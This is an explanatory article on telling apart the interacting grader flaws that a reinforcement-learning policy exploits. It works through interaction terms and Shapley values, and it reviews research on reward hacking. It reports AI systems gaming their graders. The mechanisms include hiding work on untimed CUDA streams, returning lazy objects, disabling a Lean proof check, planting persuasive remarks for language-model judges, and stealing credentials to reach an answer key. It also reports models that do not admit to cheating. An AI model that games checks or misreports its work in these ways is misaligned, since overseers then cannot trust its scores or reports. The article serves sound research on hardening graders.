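# Diagnosing which of several interacting grader flaws a trained policy exploits

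## Graders, flaws and what it means to exploit one

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces outputs, a procedure called the grader gives each output a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more common. Graders sometimes give an output credit it does not deserve, and training then strengthens the behaviour that earned the credit, just as it would strengthen good work. A grader may have several flaws of this kind at once, and a high reward alone is not enough to identify which of them the policy is exploiting.

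*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a timing exploit by a language model trained to write faster CUDA kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics processors. The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 workloads that each come with a reference implementation. The reward was the reference's running time divided by the running time of the model's program. In the first round of training, the policy reached an overall speedup of 18 times, which was entirely artificial. KernelBench timed only the work on the processor's main stream (a stream is a queue of operations), and 82 of the 250 generated programs opened extra streams and ran the work there, where it wasn't timed.

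The timer was one of several flaws. A program could return a "lazy" object, a placeholder that does its arithmetic only when something reads it. The correctness check was the first thing to read it, after the clock had stopped. A program could also quietly shrink the task's parameters, such as the batch size, to do less work. Or it could store a result under the memory address of its input and return that result whenever the address was reused. The stored result should be wrong for the new input, but the correctness check allowed a small difference at each position, and in a few cases the old result was close enough to pass.

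Li and colleagues give a count for the extra streams, but for the other loopholes they describe only the mechanism. GitHub users spotted the lazy objects. If a program opened an extra stream and also returned a lazy object, either flaw alone would be enough to make it look fast, and its score could not be used to distinguish their effects. The policy also produced some real speedups. After changing the harness and the training procedure, the team measured an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42 times.

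### Kinds of grader, and how training responds to them

KernelBench's harness is a programmatic check, like a suite of unit tests or a comparison with a known answer. The CUDA case shows that such checks can be fooled, despite their reputation for being hard to fool. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute this weakness to how little the checks examine. For example, a checker that reads only the final answer to a maths problem gives the same reward to a correct guess with invented reasoning as to a proof.

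When no program can check the work, developers often use a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. It reduces many considerations to one number, so an authoritative tone or neat formatting can raise the score more than it should. Developers also commonly use a language model as a judge to read and score the output, but its biases then affect the reward. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a set of test environments for AI agents, reports that during reinforcement learning the agent began filling its tool calls with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass incorrect work.

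Much of the research on reward and language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of outputs and the grader scores all of them. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average and adjusts for the spread of the scores. It then makes outputs that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely, regardless of how good they are in absolute terms.

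On hard tasks, GRPO can strongly reinforce a rare cheat. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), another project on writing kernels, sampled 16 responses per task. If 15 of them are honest attempts that fail and the other copies the reference implementation and passes, the copy earns the only reward in the group. The paper gives this as the likely reason its smaller models cheated so often. But GRPO can reinforce only what the policy has produced, so a flaw that no sampled output triggers has no effect on training, however large the reward for exploiting it would have been.

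### Reward hacking

The usual name for all this is reward hacking. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. It starts from two reward functions, the true one, which captures what the designer wants, and the proxy, which training uses. Write $J(\pi)$ for the reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. The two functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

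$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a three-room house for an owner who cares about all three rooms equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen, because cleaning one room never scores higher than cleaning two.

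The second proxy is safe only because the robot has so few choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that once all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, a pair of reward functions is always hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Practically every imperfect grader is therefore hackable in principle. By itself, the definition is a poor diagnostic tool, because a grader can be hackable whether or not the policy trained in a given run exploited it.

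*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the definition to a run by comparing two points in training. Reward hacking has occurred if the grader's acceptance rate rose between them while correctness fell. In one of the paper's experiments, the policy produced hacks from the start, but acceptance and correctness rose together throughout the recording, so by this test there was no reward hacking.

Read strictly, the definition also excludes the CUDA case, where true performance stayed flat instead of falling. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, calls this pattern a plateau and reserves "divergence" for runs where the true reward falls as the proxy rises. A medical model in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) diverged. Its reward from a weak judge kept rising while its score on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell. For someone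 trying to repair a grader, the two patterns differ in severity. Most people now use the term defined above for both, because they apply it whenever the proxy rises and the true reward does not.

Researchers cannot observe the true reward directly, so they substitute a reference score from a more trusted grader that is not used in training. They treat any part of the training score that the reference score does not support as unearned reward.

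A policy can exploit a grader flaw without meaning any harm. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly holds that cheating spoils a measurement because it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, also separates "grader gaming", where a model exploits a gap in the scoring system, from "solution contamination", where it gets hold of the answer, for instance by finding a walkthrough online. Grader gaming calls for changes to the grader, but contamination calls for changes to the task's surroundings, because even a perfect grader would credit a correct answer that the model had looked up.

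### Flaw, trigger and exploit

A flaw belongs to the grader and exists even if no policy ever encounters it. KernelBench's timer would have missed extra streams even if nobody had submitted a program that used one. The trigger is the feature of an output that sets the flaw off, here the launching of work on an extra stream. An exploit is a policy's behaviour of producing the trigger and earning the resulting credit often enough to matter. Using an extra stream in one program out of a thousand is hardly an exploit, but doing so in 82 out of 250 certainly is.

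Exploits do not correspond one-to-one with flaws. The small model that Baronio and colleagues trained earned credit by copying the reference implementation, by wrapping it in a try-except statement (Python's way of handling code that fails), and by inheriting the reference's own method. These three triggers arguably share one flaw, since each time the grader accepted existing code as a new kernel. The caching trick in the CUDA work, by contrast, is a single behaviour that relied on more than one flaw, because it earned credit only where the correctness check was also too loose. Counting the exploits seen in a policy's outputs will therefore usually give the wrong number of grader flaws.

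Models released in the last few weeks still cheat, at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). An overall rate is useful for comparing models, but it does not identify the loopholes behind the cheating.

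### Three questions with different answers

Someone who asks which flaw is responsible for a score may be asking which flaws the grader has, which of them raise the scores of the policy's current outputs, or which ones the policy would exploit if the others were fixed.

The flaws a grader has, the flaws a policy exploits, and the flaws it would exploit if those were fixed may differ. Suppose a grader runs each program against ten tests and awards one point if no test fails. It has three flaws: it counts a skipped test as one that did not fail, it uses the same ten inputs every time, so a program can store the answers, and it leaves the test file open to editing. After training, every wrongly credited program skips its tests. The developers fix that flaw and retrain the policy from the same starting point, and it learns to store answers instead. It does not learn to edit the test file in either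 run, because none of its samples tried to.

Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. An audit of the grader can show whether a flaw exists, without involving the policy. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three frontier models, explicitly instructed to look for hacks, found them in 22% of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. Because the models were told to look, this result is evidence about the tasks and only weak evidence of what a policy would do unprompted.

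Someone who can read the records of a policy's runs can find out what its present outputs profit from. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an attempt by the UK's AI Security Institute to do this, using a language model to monitor runs of its cybersecurity tests. Every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time. Models often tried several methods over an evaluation and occasionally tried more than one in a single run, which makes it hard to tell which method earned the score. The monitor counted attempts, including any that earned nothing, so its counts alone don't explain the scores.

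The question about what comes next is the hardest because it requires prediction. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) notes that knowing a judge's flaws does not reveal which ones a policy will exploit, then predicts this with some success from measurements made before training.

The question is also ambiguous. It may concern what the policy would do with its current weights, or what it would learn after more training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that hacks out of a narrow learned habit, such as always marking difficult tests as skipped, without reasoning about reward, from one that forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. If someone fixes the flaw that a narrow habit exploits, the habit should stop earning reward, and the model would need further training to learn a replacement.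 A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader might switch to a different flaw immediately.

Experimenters can avoid most of these difficulties by planting flaws one at a time. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) built seven graders, each with a fault at exactly one stage, and trained a policy against each while an exact grader also scored every output. Any gap between the two scores then has only one possible source, which isn't guaranteed for graders in ordinary use.

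### What depends on the answer

A diagnosis is most immediately useful for deciding what to repair. In the invented example, locking the test file is sensible, but it would not change the current score. Li and colleagues found that prompt instructions were not enough to stop the use of extra streams, and recommended changing the timer so that it waits for every stream to finish.

A repair can fail because it blocks one trigger of a flaw without fixing the flaw itself. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), policies searched for loopholes in simulated regulations while the researchers kept adding patches. In the pharmaceutical patent and credit card environments, the policies adapted to the wording of each patch and kept the underlying exploit, because many patches addressed only its visible form. A repair that does fix its flaw can still leave others exploitable. The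 audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* found one task open to separate attacks through fake packages, fake processes and fake binaries.

Baronio and colleagues saw something similar after switching to a more capable model to stop the copying. The new model wrote kernels for the trivial operations and left the expensive ones, such as convolutions, in the original PyTorch code. This is limited evidence that one exploit replaced the other, because a different model is a different policy and might have done the same from the start. Some repairs work at the first attempt. In *Gaia2*, adding one check on the style of the output stopped the trick with the code strings.

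If the known exploits vanish after a repair, the policy may have stopped exploiting the grader, or it may have moved to a flaw that nobody is monitoring. Asking the model does not settle which happened. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI is cautious about its own published results, claiming only that no model has cheated successfully as far as it knows.

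In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack them, and in simulated security tests it also stole credentials and attacked outside systems to find an answer key. The original model never did this. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in evaluations that lacked a clear grader or a harmful route to high reward, and ordinary behavioural tests showed little sign of a problem.

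## How flaws combine in a score

To learn which flaws a policy's present outputs profit from, an investigator can keep the outputs fixed and change the grader. Suppose each flaw on a list of known flaws can be opened or closed independently, and let $v(S)$ be the mean score of a stored set of outputs when only the flaws in the set $S$ are open. The outputs earn a base score, $v(\varnothing)$, when every flaw is closed, and the original grader's score when every flaw is open. The difference between these scores is the credit that the listed flaws produced together, which is difficult to divide among them.

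The outputs have to stay fixed because a policy retrained against a repaired grader would write different ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias in a reward model can redirect training towards other, correlated biases.

### Interaction terms

Take two flaws, A and B. If they work independently, opening both adds exactly the sum of what each adds alone. Any discrepancy is their interaction term:

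$$m(\{A,B\}) = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

For a set $S$ of any size, the definition is

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of flaws in $S$ and the sum runs over all its subsets, including the empty one and $S$ itself. The alternating signs take out whatever smaller groups of flaws already explain, so $m(S)$ is what the flaws in $S$ do only as a group. For a single flaw it is simply the rise in score from opening that flaw with all the others closed. Adding up $m(T)$ over every subset $T$ of $S$ gives back $v(S)$, so the terms lose no information. Game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends.

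Two flaws are additive if their interaction term is zero, for example when each adds 0.2 to the score alone and the pair adds 0.4. They are redundant if each adds 0.2 alone and the pair also adds only 0.2, so the term is −0.2. They are jointly necessary if neither adds anything alone but the pair adds 0.2, so the term is +0.2. In the CUDA work, extra streams and lazy objects were redundant ways to get a false reading from the timer, while the caching trick and the loose correctness check were jointly necessary.

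Real flaws often fall in between, and an average can hide how they combine. Suppose A and B are redundant for half of the outputs, so that either one raises the score from 0 to 1, and jointly necessary for the other half. The mean score is then 0 with both closed, 0.5 with only one open and 1 with both open. These means look additive, although the flaws are not additive for any single output. Computing the terms for each output before averaging is safer.

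The number of combinations doubles with every flaw, from 16 for four flaws to 1,024 for ten, so long lists call for designs that test only some of them. Analysts also commonly leave interactions out of the model. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a method for cancelling out the leniency or strictness of different judges, counts eight terms in a design with three factors: the overall mean, one term for each factor, one for each pair of factors, and one for all three together. Its model keeps the mean and the single-factor terms and leaves the interactions in the residual with the random noise. That is reasonable when the aim is to remove each judge's average offset, but someone diagnosing flaws needs the interactions.

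### How the scoring rule creates interaction

Flaws can interact without having anything to do with each other, because graders rarely just add up credit. Suppose every output deserves 0.6, each of two flaws is worth 0.3, and the grader caps scores at 1. Opening one flaw gives 0.9. Opening both gives 1.0 instead of 1.2, so together they are worth 0.4, and the interaction term is

$$1.0 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.6 = -0.2.$$

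Opening either flaw first raises the score by 0.3, but closing either one when both are open lowers it by only 0.1. The score ceiling alone makes the flaws look partly redundant. It also makes a flaw's apparent size depend on whether the investigator starts with both flaws closed or both open.

A pass mark can make two flaws either jointly necessary or redundant. Suppose the base score is still 0.6, and the grader awards 1 to any output that reaches 0.8 and 0 to the rest. If each flaw adds 0.1 to the underlying score, an output needs both to pass, so they are jointly necessary. If each adds 0.2, either is enough, so they are redundant. Where the grader also keeps the underlying score, an investigator can check whether the flaws interact there too. But the final reward determines what training reinforced, because the policy trained on it.

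Voting among several judges works like a pass mark. If two of three judges have different flaws, an output must trigger both flaws to win the majority, but if the two share a flaw, triggering that flaw is enough. Judges do seem to share flaws. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE* that language-model judges make correlated errors because things like verbosity influence many of them at once, and that averaging or voting can then amplify the errors.

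### Four flaws worked through

Here is an invented grader with four flaws. A language-model judge marks essays from 0 to 1, and every stored essay contains all four triggers. The judge gives 0.20 for apparent command of the subject, and it gives this credit to an essay that repeats keywords from the question (flaw K) or contains made-up citations (flaw C). An essay with both gets no more than an essay with one. The judge gives another 0.20 for apparent thoroughness, but only if the essay is long (flaw L) and also praises its own thoroughness (flaw P). With all four flaws closed, the essays score 0.50. The sixteen possible values of $v(S)$ are:

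| | L and P closed | Only L open | Only P open | L and P open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **K and C closed** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| **Only K open** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **Only C open** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **K and C open** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The original grader, with everything open, gives 0.90, so the flaws are worth 0.40 in total.

An investigator might start from the original grader and close one flaw at a time, reopening it before closing the next. Closing only K or only C doesn't change the score, because the policy still gets the same credit through the other. Closing either L or P lowers the score by 0.20. The investigator would therefore attribute all of the exploitation to L and P and none to K and C.

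A colleague might start from the fully repaired grader and restore one flaw at a time. Restoring K or C adds 0.20 to the score, while restoring L or P adds nothing. The colleague would conclude that the policy exploits K and C but not L and P.

Adding up the parts does not reveal the errors here, because closing flaws one at a time and opening them one at a time both give a total of exactly 0.40, the full gain. Closing one at a time misses the 0.20 that K and C earn and counts the 0.20 that L and P earn twice. Opening one at a time misses the 0.20 from L and P and counts the 0.20 from K and C twice. The errors cancel only because the two amounts are equal. If L and P earned 0.30 together, the full gain would be 0.50, but closing would find 0.60 and opening would find 0.40, so the totals would show that something was wrong.

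The interaction terms avoid this. Of the fifteen terms for non-empty sets, eleven are zero. The others are

$$m(\{K\}) = m(\{C\}) = 0.20,\quad m(\{K,C\}) = -0.20,\quad m(\{L,P\}) = 0.20.$$

Either K or C can add 0.20 to the score, but both together add no more than one does. L and P add 0.20 only when both are present. No term links the two pairs, so an investigator can deal with them separately.

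These terms determine which repairs are needed. To remove the credit for apparent command of the subject, the developers must fix both K and C, and fixing only one would appear to have no effect. Fixing either L or P is enough to remove the credit for apparent thoroughness. Three repairs therefore return these essays' scores to 0.50. The fourth flaw would remain in the grader. It is harmless on this evidence, but it could raise scores again in combination with something nobody has listed.

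### Shapley values

Closing K and then C, without reopening K, puts the whole loss of 0.20 on C. In the reverse order it falls on K. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, deals with this by averaging over every order. Imagine opening the $n$ flaws one after another in a random order and noting how much the score rises when flaw $i$ opens. The average rise over all $n!$ orders is the flaw's Shapley value:

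$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the full set of flaws. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the flaws in $S$ come before $i$.

In the example, K raises the score by 0.20 if it opens before C, which happens in half of the orders, and by nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.10. By symmetry, C's is also 0.10. L raises the score by 0.20 only if P is already open, which also happens in half of the orders, so L and P each get 0.10.

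Shapley values always sum to the full gain, interchangeable flaws get equal values, and a flaw that never changes the score gets zero. In this example, all four flaws get nonzero values, whereas each one-at-a-time procedure missed at least one. But a grader with four unrelated flaws worth 0.10 each would have the same Shapley values. Closing any one flaw in that grader would lower the score by 0.10, while in the grader with K, C, L and P, no single opening or closing changes the score by 0.10 from any starting point.

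The relation between the two measures explains what goes missing. A flaw's Shapley value is the sum, over every set that contains it, of the set's interaction term divided by the number of flaws in the set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

The Shapley value is $0.20 - 0.20/2 = 0.10$ for K and $0.20/2 = 0.10$ for L. The calculation splits each joint effect equally among the flaws involved and adds up the shares, so redundancy and joint necessity can produce the same number. Shapley values divide a total fairly, but someone choosing repairs needs the individual and joint effects used to calculate them.

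### Overdetermination

Philosophers of causation call the trouble with K and C overdetermination. In a standard example, two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it at the same moment. What lawyers call the "but-for" test counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. The house would still have burned down if either one of the fires had been missing, so the test wrongly counts neither as a cause.

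Closing one flaw at a time applies the but-for test to a grader by checking whether the score would have fallen without that flaw. The test misses both K and C, because closing either one alone leaves the score unchanged, even though the essays got 0.20 from those two flaws and nowhere else. It correctly counts L and P as causes, but it attributes the whole 0.20 to each, so the amounts cannot be added.

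The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a well-known repair, a test that counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. Either fire passes, because it would have been enough without the other. K also passes, because without C it is both sufficient and necessary for the credit. In a grader, a flaw passes if adding it to some combination of the other flaws raises the score. All four flaws in the example pass, and a flaw whose trigger never appears in the essays fails. The test is therefore a good way to list the flaws that may have contributed, but it does not measure how much each added to the score or show how they depend on one another.

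$v(S)$ cannot distinguish overdetermination from a case in which one flaw earns all of the credit and the other is an unused backup. This can happen if the grader looks for keywords first and checks citations only when it finds none. K then earns all of the credit, and the grader never reaches C. Every value in the table is the same in both cases. A log of the grader's steps could show which case occurred, although the developers would have to close both flaws either way.

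### Chains of exploits in agent runs

The clearest evidence that exploits combine in practice comes from AI agents, which take many actions before a grader scores the result. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) treat each weakness as a possible link and an exploit as an ordered chain of one or more links. They sort the links into seven classes by the condition the agent breaks. For example, an agent should not see protected information or control things the grader relies on, and a crash should not count as a pass.

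One reported case involved a task in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof. The agent changed a setting to switch off the kernel's check and submitted an invalid term as its proof. The grader ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch, but still awarded full marks. The exploit required both control over a setting that the grader trusted and a submission channel that let the setting through, so blocking either would have stopped it.

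Three annotators reviewed 456 records of agent runs. They found reward hacking in 314, or 69%, and divided it into 419 episodes, counting repeated attempts through the same channel as one. Of the 314 runs, 80 contained more than one independent episode. In 110 episodes, the agent began by exploiting one weakness and ended by exploiting a different one, and in 106 of these the two weaknesses belonged to different classes. In the most common route, with 24 cases, the agent went from controlling something the grader trusted to controlling where the reward came from. In another 21 cases, it went from the same starting point to a failure that the grader treated as a pass.

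These records are good evidence that chains and multiple exploits exist, but they don't reliably show how common either is among agents in general. Zheng and colleagues drew the records from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. They kept runs with complete files and do not describe random sampling. Public checks run by the maintainers of one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3, supplied 383 of the 456 records. The collection also includes exploits that someone deliberately elicited.

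The counts also do not measure reward. In a task based on the game Civilization VI, an agent used the sandbox's own control service to place its answer in a protected folder. The annotators recorded a chain of two links, but the grader rejected the answer and the reward was zero. The Lean agent also tried to tamper with stored build files but gave up, and that attempt contributed nothing to its full marks. According to Zheng and colleagues, the benchmarks' own records show a connection to the reward for almost none of the attempts. The 80 runs with several independent episodes might therefore contain redundant exploits, additive exploits, or one exploit that worked and others that failed. Distinguishing these cases would require values of $v(S)$ for each run.

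Chains also make a grader harder to audit. On Terminal-Bench 3, an existing scanner called BenchJack found 48% of the links that agents had used, over five attempts, but only 23% of the complete chains. BenchShield's scanner found 80% of the links and 77% of the chains. An audit can therefore find many of the individual flaws and still miss most of the ways agents combine them.

Zheng and colleagues also examined which exploits each of six standard security measures would have blocked on its own. Running the grader in a separate environment did best, removing the exploitable routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for four of the seven classes. They counted a task as fixed for a class only if the measure blocked every episode involving that class, so a measure that closed one of two open routes got no credit. This is a sensible guard against redundant routes, but it doesn't show what two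 measures might achieve together when neither is enough alone.

### Biases of language-model judges

Language-model judges allow cleaner experiments because a researcher can add a trigger to a response and change nothing else. But much of the evidence concerns one bias at a time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve single-bias tests, and the median language-model judge from 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges, though it used only one rubric and one measure of length. A trigger that has a small effect alone could still have a larger one when combined with another, as in the invented grader, where length affects the score only if the response also contains self-praise.

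*BiAxisBias* (2026), which tests language models for bias in general, acknowledges that its main set of 18 conditions cannot identify interactions because it changes one factor at a time. A separate analysis tested seven models on every combination of task, perspective, role and sentiment. The largest two-way interaction, between task and sentiment, ranged from 0.019 to 0.113 across the models.

The best direct measurements of two triggers acting on one judge come from Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, who added persuasive remarks to wrong solutions of maths problems. The remarks had no bearing on the maths, so any rise in the score, which ran from 0 to 5, was undeserved. They tried seven kinds of persuasion singly on 14 judges, then every pair on one of them, Qwen 2.5 14B. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, that judge gave the plain solutions 3.02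 on average. An appeal to consistency with its earlier verdicts raised this to 3.10, and an appeal to its identity as a logical model raised it to 3.06. With both, the score was 3.34. The interaction term is

$$3.34 - 3.10 - 3.06 + 3.02 = 0.20,$$

which is more than the two separate gains put together. Across all six sets of problems, the term for this pair lies between 0.09 and 0.20.

Not every pair behaves like this. The two appeals that worked best on this judge individually were consistency and reciprocity, which asks the judge to repay the effort that went into the solution. Their interaction term ranges from 0.00 to 0.09, so their effects nearly add. On the AMC competition problems, a claim that most people agree with the solution barely changed the score (3.52, against 3.53 without it), and the appeal to identity added 0.05. Together they added 0.24, so they combine much as L and P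 do in the invented example.

Hwang and colleagues published figures for only the ten most effective of the 21 pairs, a selection that favours pairs that reinforce each other. The other eleven could easily include redundant pairs. Rounding can shift each of these terms by up to 0.02, which is too little to explain the larger ones. But the judge is small and old, so those larger terms can't be assumed to be typical of current judges.

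Judges can differ completely in how they combine two inputs. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 judges score answers to questions about images, then blanked out the image, deleted the question, or did both. A judge should lower its score sharply each time, because it can no longer check the answer. They measured the fall in score as a share of the largest possible fall.

| Judge | No image | No question | Neither |
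|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

With GPT-5.1 as the judge, removing both the image and the question lowers the score no more than removing one. On average, about a fifth of the possible score depends on having the two together, and the rest remains without either. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removing both lowers the score by more than the two separate drops combined, which suggests that each input partly substitutes for the other, as K does for C. The separate drops for Claude Opus 4.5 add up to 1.27 on a scale that stops at 1, so they could not have been additive however the judge behaved. The comparison is rough because the measure ignores any case in which the score rose, and the experiment removed evidence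 instead of adding triggers. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an interaction term estimated for one grader applies to another.

Some studies find no interaction. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) told ten judges that a selection of story ingredients was their own or another model's, regardless of who had produced it. The judges scored each selection from 1 to 7, and the label "your own" raised the score by 0.43 compared with the other label. The interaction between the label and the true author was −0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a second experiment with research proposals gave the same result. The judges were evidently not using the label to confirm a suspicion about whose work it was. The study is weaker evidence about how two active biases combine, because true authorship had no effect of its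 own. Chae and colleagues had paired pieces that each judge scored alike without labels, which left little for authorship to explain.

Even the estimated effect of a single trigger depends on what else is in the analysis. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used language models as simulated jurors to study how three factors related to a reduction in severity. One analysis treated the factors as separate and additive. Another included their joint effects, and two of the three factors then had mostly negative effects on their own because the joint terms had absorbed their positive effect. Both analyses can be correct because they are for different questions, just as the two investigators answered different questions about K, C, L and P.

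Researchers sometimes study interaction by applying a remedy for one bias and measuring the others, but the results are harder to interpret. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tried this with five judges, scoring each bias from −1 to 1. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for formatted text from 0.68 to 0.49, but adding a scoring rubric and judging each pair in both orders raised it to 0.73. Judging in both orders, a remedy for position bias, changed the preference for formatting by at most 0.06 and the preference for length by at most 0.16. A new prompt may alter the judge in many ways at once, so none of these remedies removes one flaw while leaving the others unchanged.

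Soumik originally reported larger and more consistent side effects. The first analysis identified the longer response by its position in the pair, but that position varied, so the analysis mixed up two biases. Much of the apparent interaction disappeared once the calculation used the actual lengths.

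## Separating unearned reward from real improvement

The invented grader gave the essays 0.90, and the example simply stipulated that they deserved 0.50, which left 0.40 to divide among the four flaws. With a real grader, an investigator can close only the flaws on the list, and the remaining score may still include credit from flaws that nobody has noticed. A reference score gives a separate estimate of what the outputs deserve. Write $R_{\text{train}}$ for the original grader's mean score and $R_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference grader's mean score on the same outputs. The unearned reward is

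$$R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{ref}} = \bigl[R_{\text{train}} - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \bigl[v(\varnothing) - R_{\text{ref}}\bigr].$$

Here $R_{\text{train}} - v(\varnothing)$ is the credit from the listed flaws, and $v(\varnothing) - R_{\text{ref}}$ is what remains unexplained once they are repaired. If a reference grader gave the essays 0.45, the unearned reward would be 0.45, and the four flaws would account for 0.40 of it. The other 0.05 would have to come from an unlisted flaw or an error in the reference.

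Training often improves a policy and teaches it exploits at the same time. When it does, an investigator who divides the whole rise in the training score among the grader's flaws will attribute some real improvement to them.

### A panel of stronger judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this split in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the medical model whose reward kept rising after its benchmark score had peaked. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, each with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A language model, the training verifier, judged whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

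Three judges from different model families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the two rewards comes from the graders' verdicts. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising. By the panel's standard, the weak verifier's gains after step 250 did not reflect better answers.

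To see what training was adding at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel judges rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{c \in X} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}.$$

Here $C$ is the set of criteria newly credited at a checkpoint, $X$ is the subset that the whole panel rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. If the newly credited criteria carry 10 points of weight and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%.

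Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These runs used a policy with 7 billion parameters. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest model. Each configuration ran only once.

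The rate covers only new credit, not what the verifier was already crediting, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the reward was unearned. Some criteria also count as new only because the policy happened to word an answer differently this time. The rate is useful for seeing when most new credit comes from exploitation, but the total to divide among flaws is still the gap between the two rewards.

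### Gaps in the rubric

The panel applies the same rubric as the training verifier, so its reward can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, both with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

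The rubric weights may explain why the judges' overall rating fell by 1.02 on the original prompts. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length. The link to the weights is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the policy with different weights. But it fits the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where 22.5% of the weight concerned errors and unwanted content and the rating fell by only 0.24.

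The rubric's omissions make the total unearned reward harder to measure. The panel's rubric-based reward counts the extra completeness as earned, so $R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{ref}}$ excludes any credit that came from those omissions. Judging without the rubric exposes the problem, but it produces preferences and ratings instead of rewards, and there is no obvious way to add these to the difference.

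### Why failure types are not yet causes

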